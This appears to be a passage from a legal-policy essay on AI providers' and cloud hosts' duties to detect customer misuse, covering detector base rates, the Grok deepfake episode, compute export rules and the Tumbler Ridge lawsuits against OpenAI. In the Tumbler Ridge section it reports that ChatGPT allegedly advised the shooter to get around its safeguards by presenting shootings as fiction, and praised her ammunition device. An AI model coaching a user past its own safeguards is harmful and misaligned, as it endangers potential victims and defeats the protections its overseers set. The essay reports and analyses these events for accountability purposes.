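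Now that OpenAI has published a description of how fake law firms behave, its staff would find it harder to argue, as a legal defense, that they didn't recognize the next one.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and 100 of them belong to people planning serious harm. Its detector catches 90% of the dangerous accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, which is better than most filters. It will flag 90 dangerous accounts and about 10,000 harmless ones. A flagged account is almost 900 times as likely to be dangerous as an average account, but still more than 99% likely to be harmless.

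No court should treat a 0.9% chance as a "high probability" under either the criminal test or the export rules. The flag is a reason to review the account, and a review changes the odds quickly. Under the table's assumptions, a reviewer who reads the conversations keeps 95% of the dangerous accounts on the list and 2% of the harmless ones. Questioning the remaining customers and independently checking their answers is assumed to keep 90% of the dangerous accounts still listed and 5% of the harmless ones.

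| Stage | Dangerous accounts | Harmless accounts | Chance that an account is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the detector | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After a reviewer reads the conversations | about 86 | about 200 | 30% |
| After questions and independent checks | about 77 | about 10 | 88% |

On these assumptions, the probability of misuse becomes "high" somewhere between the reviewer's reading and the end of the inquiry. But the percentages describe the conversations as a group, and the legal test is what someone believed about a particular account. A reviewer may find 280 of the remaining conversations ambiguous and be nearly certain about one that contains a ransom note addressed to a real hospital. For that account, the probability is already high before the third stage, and a manager who hears about it and then cancels the inquiry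 is close to willful blindness.

The odds improve this fast only if each stage brings new information. A reviewer who reads the same two sentences that set off the detector will make many of the same mistakes.

Reviewing 10,090 flags at fifteen minutes each would also take about 2,500 hours, or sixteen people working full time for a month. A provider can reduce this work by starting with the accounts that are more likely to be dangerous. Suppose half of the dangerous accounts are among 100,000 customers who recently asked for much higher usage limits. The same detector would flag 45 dangerous accounts and about 100 harmless ones in that group, so nearly a third of its flags would be right before any human review. A sign that is weak on its own, such as a strange payment, can therefore be very useful for deciding which flags to read first.

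### A red-flag list for AI providers

A model provider could write its own version of the export regulator's list, using signs from the drug and export cases and from the misuse reports:

| Group | Red flag | What to ask or check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The work doesn't fit the customer's stated business | What the work is for, confirmed by someone the customer doesn't control |
| Identity | The company, its address or its professional license can't be found | Public registers, before granting higher limits |
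| Identity | The account shares details with one that the provider closed for misuse | Whether the same people run it, and what has changed |
| Payment | A stranger to the contract pays the bills | Who the payer is, and why it pays |
| Payment | Many supposedly unrelated accounts use one source of payment | Whether they are one business; review them together |
| Pattern of use | Volume, hours or type of work changes suddenly | Whether someone has stolen the customer's access key |
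| Pattern of use | The model keeps refusing requests on the same subject | The whole series of requests, read by a person |
| Pattern of use | The customer asks for zero retention soon after a flag | The flag first; postpone the request until staff resolve it |
| Content | A threat or a forged credential names a real person or organization | Human review the same day |
| Content | The user describes a criminal job or purpose | Whether it is fiction, research or a joke, using the rest of the account |
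| Outside warning | Police, a victim or another company links an account to harm | The account's records, which staff should preserve while they check |
| Outside warning | Many people complain about the same feature | How often the feature produces the harm; whether to switch it off meanwhile |

Each of these signs has innocent explanations. Parent companies pay their subsidiaries' bills, and novelists write threats. An unexpected language or location is especially weak evidence on its own. OpenAI's investigators noticed that a self-described Hong Kong consultancy wrote its prompts in the simplified characters typical of mainland China, but they also saw that it tried to recruit US officials and made a pattern of vague, lucrative offers. A rule based only on the characters would mostly flag people who had moved to Hong Kong from the mainland.

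A ban on fraud in a provider's usage policy gives the provider a right to close a fraudster's account, but it doesn't specify which signs require employees to ask questions, or who should ask them. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Child abuse material or other harm to children appeared explicitly in 21 of the policies, and weapons in only seven. Twelve of the developers released their main models' weights, so they mostly couldn't see the uses they prohibited. Klyman found that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their rules, and warned that very strict enforcement could shut out researchers and useful work.

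Since then, the misuse reports have made enforcement somewhat more visible, and identity checks have become stricter for the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic sells its Mythos models only to approved partners, while Fable is generally available under the retention rule. Ordinary sign-up checks are much weaker, judging by those 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

### Grok and misuse by a crowd

A list of red flags for individual accounts is little help when many people misuse the same feature at once. Around the end of 2025, many people used Grok, xAI's chatbot built into the social network X, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexual images.

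The fullest official account of the misuse of Grok's image editor is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). In July 2025 xAI gave Grok an image editor that was better at preserving a real person's face. On December 23 and 24 it added a button for editing pictures on X, including other people's. The companies say that "adversarial users" then got around the safeguards. They say they learned of the problem and began investigating on December 28. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, or over 11,000 an hour, including more than 23,000 images of children. The commissioner took no position on the exact number.

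In mid-January, X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the block applied to all users, but only in places where such editing was illegal.

A detector that looked for unusual accounts could have missed most of this, since someone who made a single image would hardly have stood out. A running count of sexual images would have shown it within hours. But when the commissioner asked how many harmful images the separate Grok app had produced, xAI said it had no reliable way to tell. X reported removing 126 posts after complaints from Canadian users, but that figure depends on who complained and is a poor guide to the number of images. Being unable to count may be plain neglect, unless somebody chose not to count because they suspected the answer.

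By December 28, though, the companies behind Grok knew the feature was producing these images. In *Taamneh*, the social media companies' general knowledge of misuse was not enough to make them liable for terrorists' acts. Grok's case differs because xAI's own model made the images, so regulators could examine the conduct of the companies behind Grok without treating them as anyone's accomplice.

X and xAI told the Canadian privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. He disagreed in June 2026, because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business. He found that they had broken privacy law by using people's images without valid consent, and that they hadn't yet shown that their improved safeguards worked. He recommended that X suspend Grok until it had comprehensive privacy safeguards, according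 to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026), but he can't fine the companies or order them to comply. They rejected his conclusions and said they take all reasonable steps against such material. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that xAI also committed to looking for problem images instead of waiting for complaints. That same week, *Wired* found dozens of nonconsensual sexual images still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

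The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create before harm occurs. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of users. Vergnolle argues that Grok belonged in X's assessments. If the European Commission agrees, it could, without proving what any executive believed, penalize X for leaving Grok out, much as American prosecutors did with TD Bank's unmonitored payments. The Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026.

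Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation into X on January 12 and was still publishing updates on it in October.

The most serious accusation comes from Oregon and Virginia, which sued SpaceX, now the owner of xAI, in November 2026. They allege that the company deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company responded with a long public statement about protecting children. If the states can prove their allegation, the case would look less like a failure to notice misuse and more like Backpage, where prosecutors argued that the company had shaped its business around the crime.

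*xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that xAI sued one user in July, accusing him of making sexualized images of adults and children. Lawsuits against individuals may deter a few people, but they can't keep up with thousands of images an hour. A provider facing that volume needs to sample what the feature is producing and switch it off if the sample is bad. On the first day, xAI could have drawn the same kind of sample that AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, later analyzed. Of about 20,000 Grok images from the week beginning December 25, more than half showed people in minimal clothing, and about 400 showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

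## What a cloud host should ask of its customers

A cloud host usually knows much less about its customers' work than a model provider does. If the ransomware gang rents an ordinary server for $40 a month, the host sees a name, a payment card, the internet addresses the gang logs in from and how much data moves in and out, but not the ransom notes. Hosts generally promise not to read what customers store, many customers encrypt it, and some chips can keep data encrypted even while processing it.

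Honest customers also want their files kept private, so a host that can't read them isn't avoiding the truth like the manager who switched off a filter. But what the host can be said to know then depends mostly on what it asked customers before renting them machines, and on whether anyone paid attention to the bills and complaints afterwards.

For large AI jobs, the bills reveal quite a lot. A host can estimate how much computing a customer has used:

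total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × share of that speed actually achieved

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at a precision that developers commonly use for training. A customer who rents 10,000 of them for 90 days and achieves 40% of that speed will perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. Training a large model is one of the few kinds of work that need so many. The host can work this out without opening a file, but it can't tell whether the model will translate novels or help design missiles.

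### The customer identification rule that stalled

In their 2023 paper *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud hosts adopt customer checks like those used in banking. Hosts would verify who was renting very large amounts of computing, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Small customers would fall below a threshold and be unaffected. Egan and Heim also pointed out that a host can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, whereas a chip that has gone abroad is hard to recover.

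In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have required US hosts to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small, and to make sure their foreign resellers did the same. Hosts would have collected names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Those with a good program for deterring abuse could have sought an exemption from the identity checks. The rule would also have required hosts to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

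Commerce had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement. The order behind the identity checks, which Trump had signed in January 2021, survived, but the proposal appears to have stalled.

*Governing Through the Cloud*, a March 2024 paper by Heim, Egan and several colleagues, develops the idea more fully. It gives hosts four jobs: securing models and data, keeping records, verifying what customers say about their work, and enforcing rules by limiting or ending access. Much of the record keeping needs only information that hosts already collect for billing. Verification is harder. A host can often tell from chip use and network traffic that a customer is probably training a model, but it would need the customer's cooperation to check the training data.

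### The 2025 policy statement on training AI models

Export controls have since done some of what the stalled rule was meant to do, though for years they hardly touched cloud computing. The export regulator, BIS, concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in another country.

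The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) narrowed that freedom in May 2025. It concerns companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, which are called "covered customers" below. Three activities may require a license:

1. supplying advanced chips to a host that will use them to train AI models for a covered customer
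2. changing the use or the user of chips that a host already has, so that they train models for a covered customer
3. giving any support or service, as a US person or company, that may assist such training.

The third matters most to hosts inside the United States, because a company that rents out chips in Virginia provides a service even though it exports nothing.

All three depend on knowledge, which in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. A supplier or host must know both that the chips will train models for a covered customer and that the model will serve a military-intelligence purpose or help with weapons of mass destruction. A host may learn from its contract and bills that it is training models for a covered customer, but it will seldom learn what the model is for, because a customer that plans to hand its model to an intelligence agency has no reason to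 mention it.

The statement partly makes up for this by repeating the ban on self-blinding. That ban would cover a host that told its sales staff never to ask about military customers. The regulator also warned that it could add foreign companies to the Entity List for training such models, even if they had broken no export rule. A host in Malaysia could therefore lose its supply of US chips without anyone proving what it knew.

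In January 2026 the regulator set license terms for sales of certain advanced chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). The company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using them remotely. That company is best placed to know who logs in, but it is in China, where American officials would struggle to inspect its customer files, and it may be reluctant to turn away a military laboratory.

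### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It added 15 CFR § 744.24, which requires a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips with knowledge that they will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to covered customers.

The rule depends on how much computing the customer gets and where its headquarters or ultimate parent is, not on what its model is for, as the policy statement does. A host can count the chips in its own buildings. Ownership is harder to establish, but a host can investigate it without reading anybody's data. The rule's summary says that data centers and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on ownership, including indirect ownership and control.

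A supplier is judged on what it knows at the time of the transaction. If Nvidia ships chips to a host in Brazil that honestly plans to serve Brazilian banks, Nvidia doesn't break this rule when the host changes its plans a year later, but the host might. Morrison Foerster explains that moving from permitted work to serving covered customers above the threshold counts as a new transfer, even if the chips don't move and the host had no part in the original export. A host therefore has to check again when a customer's owner changes or one large customer replaces another.

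A host also cannot avoid the rule by buying servers built abroad. Export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of US parts, but this one applies to the covered chips in any machine.

### How many chips is "significant"?

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. A host therefore reaches the threshold with about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. With Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, it takes around 334 chips.

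This is small by the standards of the largest AI developers. With 759 H100s running at 40% of their training speed, a customer could repeat the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in about twelve days. A training run of 10^26 operations, the scale at which the 2023 executive order required American developers to report, would take more than ten years. Customers below the threshold can therefore do a good deal of research and commercial work, but have little chance of training a leading model from scratch.

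The rule adds together "linked" data centers, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The effect is easiest to see with a single covered customer that rents H100s:

| Arrangement | TPP | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| One site with 760 chips | 12.0 million | Yes, just |
| Two linked sites with 400 chips each | 12.6 million together | Yes |
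| Two separate sites with 400 chips each | 6.3 million at each | No |
| Two unconnected hosts with 700 chips each | 11.1 million at each | No, as far as either host can see |

Splitting the chips between sites hampers a customer that wants to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and a slow connection delays these exchanges. It matters much less to a customer that wants to run a finished model for many users, since each request can go to either site. The linking test therefore addresses the concern about training fairly well but does less to limit the use of existing models.

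Morrison Foerster advises hosts with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves covered customers. This is lawful planning if the sites are really separate. But if a customer asks for 750 chips at each of four sites and then wants a fast private line between them, the arrangement starts to look like what money launderers did when they kept their Binance transactions at two bitcoin. Export law also forbids transactions meant to evade its rules, and the request for the line would be good evidence of that intent.

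It is less clear whether a host should add together the computing it supplies to several small customers. Wiley describes the threshold in terms of computing supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If eight unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s from one data center, no firm comes near the limit, but their combined TPP exceeds it. A cautious host would use the combined figure until the regulator gives a clear answer.

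There is also an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. It brings the customer's purpose back in. A Chinese retailer could rent 5,000 chips to recommend shoes and use them at night to train a chatbot. A host relying on the exception needs to compare the retailer's description with how the chips behave. Recommending products to shoppers usually produces traffic that rises and falls with the shopping day, whereas training a large model tends to keep every chip busy for weeks. (Retailers train their recommender systems as well, so the host would still have to ask.)

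### Hosts that already had Chinese customers

A data center that was already supplying significant computing to covered customers must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Under the rule's wording, applying by then isn't enough. The threatened consequence is unusual, and sounds more like losing access to new chips than a fine for what the host has already done.

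The legality of what hosts did before November remains in dispute. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave covered customers remote access. Hosts can cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014, while the regulator can cite its May 2025 statement and the text of the new rule, which describes the rule as a "logical extension of existing controls". A great deal of money may depend on the answer, because if some of the chips in those data centers got there unlawfully, General Prohibition Ten could make it risky for anyone who knows this to repair, finance or resell them.

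A host in this position should work out what it knew and when. A customer file showing that the host asked about military uses in June 2025 and checked the answers would help it under either reading of the law.

### Knowledge without reading the content

Two cases outside export law show how a company can learn what a customer is doing without looking at the customer's data.

In *G.G. v. Salesforce.com* (2023), a mother and her daughter, who had run away from home at 13, sued the software company Salesforce. A trafficker had advertised the girl for sex on Backpage, which had bought software from Salesforce to manage its relations with advertisers. The complaint alleged that Salesforce had met with Backpage repeatedly to assess its needs and tailored its support to them. By then, prosecutors and news reports had publicly linked Backpage to sex trafficking for years. Salesforce answered that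 it had supplied ordinary business software and didn't know about this girl.

The Seventh Circuit let the claim go ahead by two votes to one. Federal trafficking law lets victims sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that they "knew or should have known" has engaged in trafficking. The majority held that the venture could be Backpage's business as a whole, so the plaintiffs didn't have to show that Salesforce knew about G.G. in particular or had read her advertisement.

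The Salesforce decision addressed only whether the complaint's allegations were sufficient, and its reach depends on the wording of the trafficking statute. A hospital suing a ransomware gang's host for aiding and abetting would have a much harder time. But the allegations would worry any host whose account managers meet quarterly with a notorious customer. Salesforce's staff allegedly learned about Backpage by helping it grow, and a host that designs a custom cluster learns about the customer's plans in the same way.

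Microsoft's dispute over its work for the Israeli military shows what a company's own records can reveal. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. It added that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own machines. In August the *Guardian*, with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

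Microsoft ordered a new review, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Smith said the reviewers had examined Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents and messages without opening the customer's content. They found support for parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands.

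Microsoft acted under its terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and no court had found it liable. Its privacy promise is a fair explanation for why it hadn't heard the recordings, but a weaker one for why it hadn't understood its own bills and emails sooner. Those may have meant little, though, until journalists explained what the storage was for. After such a report, a host can't reasonably say that it has no way to check.

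The EU's Digital Services Act takes a similar approach. A host that stores customers' material is generally not liable for it if the host doesn't actually know it is illegal, and governments may not impose a general duty to monitor. But in a claim for damages, the host can lose this protection if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent and doesn't act quickly.

### Sanctions on criminals' hosts

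Some hosts, which the trade calls "bulletproof", advertise that they will ignore complaints from victims and the police. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host they accused of supplying servers to users of the LockBit ransomware. The US Treasury sanctioned another Russian host, Aeza Group, in July, alleging that it served ransomware and password-stealing gangs, and sanctioned a third, Media Land, in November.

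The Treasury can impose sanctions on a foreign host without first proving a crime to a jury. After that, American companies generally may not deal with that host, and they can face civil penalties even if they didn't know whom they were dealing with. This makes it risky for ordinary hosts to let customers resell their services, because a bulletproof host may rent servers and internet addresses from an ordinary host and sublet them. The ordinary host then sees only one busy customer that pays on time.

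Sanctioned hosts also change their names. In November 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Hypercore, a company registered in Britain, which it said Aeza had used to move its internet addresses after the July sanctions. A cloud host that screened only for the name "Aeza" would have missed Hypercore, but it might have caught the connection by asking why a new company was bringing a large block of addresses and who had used them the month before.

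### Foreign rivals, privacy, shell companies and small crimes

Hosts have long warned that customer checks would drive business to foreign rivals. This was a good argument against the January 2024 proposal, which applied to US hosts and their resellers, so a customer who disliked the questions could go to a European company. It is weaker against the November rule, which is tied to the chips and so also covers foreign hosts that use them. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-headquartered companies that file monthly reports. That should give American hosts an advantage in those countries. The argument still applies to data centers that run on Chinese chips, and will get stronger if those chips improve.

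The best answer to the privacy objection is to ask less of small customers. A journalist who rents a server to receive leaked documents may be in danger if someone steals the host's file of customers' passports, and a rule covering every foreign customer would have created many such files. A rule that covers only customers renting hundreds of advanced chips or more mostly affects companies. Asking those companies who owns them reveals much less than reading their data would, though a start-up may reasonably worry about describing an unannounced product to a host that also sells AI services.

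Shell companies are a bigger problem for a rule based on where a customer is headquartered. A Chinese laboratory can set up a company in Singapore with a local director and rent the chips in its name. But a large cluster of 800 H100s would cost about $17.5 million a year to rent, assuming a price of $2.50 per chip per hour. A three-week-old company with no products can't pay that from its own sales, so the host can ask where the money comes from. A well-funded front with a plausible business will still get through sometimes.

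No threshold of this kind catches harmful uses that need little computing. Eight H100s, about 1% of the November threshold, can run many capable downloaded models. The gang's $40 server needs no AI chip. Heim and Egan's proposals were not meant for such cases, and lowering the threshold enough to cover them would mean investigating almost every customer. Hosts will mostly learn about small-scale crime from victims, security researchers and the police, so they need to read complaints and match them to accounts.

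### Questions for each kind of customer

A host could begin its closer checks well below the legal limit, for instance at 100 advanced chips, which would give it time to investigate before a growing customer reaches 760:

| Customer | What to ask | What would support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a paid account | Who are you, and does somebody else pay the bill? | A verified payment method and a contact who replies to complaints |
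| A reseller | Who uses the servers, and how do you check them? | A sample of its customer files and a list of accounts it has closed |
| A customer with 100 chips or more | Where are your headquarters, who is your ultimate parent, and where does the money come from? | Company registers, audited accounts and the name on the bank transfers |
| The same customer | What will the chips do, and who will use the result? | A project plan that matches the later pattern of use |
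| A covered customer nearing the threshold | What else do you and your affiliates rent, and will you connect the sites? | A signed statement, compared with the host's network records |
| Any large customer whose owner, payer or type of work changes | What has changed, and why? | A contract that requires notice, plus the host's own billing alerts |

A host should require a reseller to answer the same questions about its largest users that the host asks its own customers. Otherwise a covered customer could rent 2,000 chips through a small company in Jakarta, and the host would know only that company's name.

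Written answers are useful even when they are false, because the host can use them to show that the customer deceived it. The host can do this only if its own records didn't contradict the answers. If a customer signs a form giving its headquarters as Singapore while a parent company in Shenzhen pays every invoice, the host's accounts department has already seen the red flag.

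## What to do once a red flag has been found

A bank that can't explain a payment must report it, and an exporter with a red flag must resolve its doubts or hold back the goods. US law gives AI providers almost no such instructions. A provider that finds something alarming in an account, other than child sexual abuse material, generally decides for itself what to do, and a court may examine that decision years later.

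The options run roughly from mild to drastic:

| Option | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inquire, by reading more of the account or questioning the customer | It clears up most false alarms | It takes time, and questions can tip off a criminal |
| Restrict the account | It stops the most dangerous use while staff inquire, and they can easily reverse it | The user may notice and switch to another company |
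| Ban the user | The provider stops helping someone it suspects | The provider also stops seeing what that person does |
| Stop the user from returning | A ban means little if a new email address defeats it | Matching phones, devices or payment cards also catches relatives who share them |
| Preserve the records | Police, victims and wrongly banned users may all need them | The provider holds private conversations for longer |
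| Tell the police or a possible victim | It may be the only way to prevent an attack | A mistake can bring armed officers to an innocent person's door |

Staff don't have to take these steps in the order listed. For example, they should preserve the records before banning anyone, because closing an account may start the automatic deletion of its contents.

How far a provider should go depends partly on whether the person needs the model. Closing a ransomware gang's account hinders the gang if it relies on the model for its ransom notes and code. Somebody planning to shoot people can do it without a chatbot, so a ban may do nothing to protect the victims.

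### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI had to make this decision in June 2025. Its software flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. The account belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. After staff reviewed the account, OpenAI closed it but did not tell the police, and Van Rootselaar opened another.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) gives the toll as eight. Reports of nine deaths, such as TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), include the shooter. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's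 ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that another 27 people were injured.

Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that reviewers had considered a police referral in June but had not found "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who came back, but the company discovered the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*).

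The main factual dispute is about what happened between the review and the ban. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports that the plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account believed Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The plaintiffs disagree somewhat about who rejected that recommendation. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that suits announced in September blame the global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane. British Columbia's complaint blames Altman and other senior executives. OpenAI denies the claims about the global affairs team.

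| Subject | What OpenAI accepts | What plaintiffs allege | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first account | Staff reviewed it, and the company banned it without telling police | More senior people overruled reviewers who wanted to call the police | The conversations did not meet its threshold for referral |
| The second account | Its system failed to catch it | The shooter used it to plan the attack | Her use of ChatGPT fell by over 90% after she complained about a new version |
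| ChatGPT's replies | The two sides are disputing real conversations | ChatGPT engaged with her violent fantasies, and an update in fall 2025 gave her easier access to violent content | The plaintiffs quote selectively; ChatGPT refused her over 1,800 times and suggested professional help over 500 times |
| A call to the police | It would refer the same account today | A call would have prevented the shooting | The law did not require one |

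OpenAI's figures on refusals and usage come from a court filing described in IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The 1,800 refusals help OpenAI answer the claim that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter, but repeated refusals on one subject are themselves a red flag. If many of the 1,800 came from the second account, OpenAI will have to explain why nobody noticed.

According to The Canadian Press, the magazine *Mother Jones* found that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction, and had called an ammunition device she made "super cute".

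OpenAI looked, and people at the company read what it found, so this was not willful blindness, at least for the first account. The suits are mostly about what the company owed to strangers after that.

### The lawsuits so far

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said witnesses of the shooting brought 30 new suits because OpenAI had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province announced its own suit on September 21 (Mall, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*, 2026). It wants OpenAI to pay for the emergency response and the town's recovery, and the court to order changes in how the company handles threats of violence. By mid-November, OpenAI faced 41 suits in federal court in California over the shooting. They accuse it of negligence, and some also of aiding and abetting the shooter.

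OpenAI first tried to move the cases to Canada. It argued that the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials who could explain the attack were there, beyond the reach of a California subpoena (MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026)). It also listed firearms regulation among the local issues (Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026)). This suggests its likely argument on causation, that other institutions had a better chance to prevent the shooting.

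The plaintiffs replied on November 5 that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. They also said British Columbia's wrongful death rules could limit some families to recovering little more than funeral costs, so the choice of court may matter as much as the verdict.

On November 18 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the suits. It argued that it had no duty to warn anyone, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. The free-speech argument is relevant to what ChatGPT wrote, but it is much less useful against the claim that OpenAI's employees should have called the police.

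On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to seal the chat logs in full but allowed narrow redactions, including for advice on making weapons. The requests to dismiss the cases and to move them to Canada still appeared to be pending as of December 8.

### The Florida State University suit

In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also says it had no duty to warn. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what the shooter was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

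That defense would be much harder to use in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where staff had read the conversations and considered a referral. The court in the Florida case would first have to decide what OpenAI could have learned from an account that, according to the company, gave no warning of an attack. If the plaintiff found that a filter had flagged the account before the shooting, the Florida case would be more like the Tumbler Ridge cases.

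### Does a provider have a duty to warn?

American courts don't usually require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person's crime. The main exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman whom the psychologist could easily have identified. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain the patient, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and the patient killed her.

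The California Supreme Court held that therapists have a special relationship with their patients. A therapist who concludes, or by the profession's standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone else must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

Courts and legislators soon limited this duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighborhood, and he then did so. The same court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable child. Under a California statute, therapists can now be liable for failing to warn only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. Texas's highest court refused to adopt any duty to warn.

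Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school in Tumbler Ridge, relies on the California psychotherapist rule. According to McIntyre, Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

OpenAI is right about the license, but that may not settle the question, since judges created the *Tarasoff* duty and can extend it. Its better argument is that a reviewer knows much less than a therapist. A therapist may have spent months with a patient and can ask more questions, while the reviewer sees text from a stranger who may be writing a novel. Even trained therapists are not very good at predicting violence.

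The families' best argument is that once a company's trained staff have read a user's messages and concluded that the user may well kill someone, the company must take some reasonable step, such as calling the police. A judge could hold this without treating a chatbot as a therapist. The duty would be new but narrow, and it would not cover accounts that nobody had reviewed. *Thompson* would remain an obstacle if Van Rootselaar never identified a target. It is a weaker objection to a duty to call the police, though, because the police can visit a suspect without knowing who the victim would be.

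### When a provider may tell the police

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing the messages' contents. An emergency exception allows, but does not oblige, a provider to give the contents to a government agency if it believes in good faith that "danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay.

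The wording of the emergency exception may have encouraged providers to wait for signs of an imminent attack, because a vague plan for next year is hard to describe as an emergency. The exception also covers sending messages only to American government agencies, not to possible victims. A US provider that wants to send messages to Canadian police may therefore be safer going through the FBI.

It is unclear whether any of this applies to chatbots. OpenAI cited the Act when it asked to keep the Tumbler Ridge logs sealed, but Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act covers ChatGPT or that the company couldn't consent to the release itself. The Act lets the intended recipient of a message consent to its disclosure, and OpenAI is arguably the recipient of messages to ChatGPT. If other courts agree with Corley, providers will find it harder to cite the Act as a reason for staying silent.

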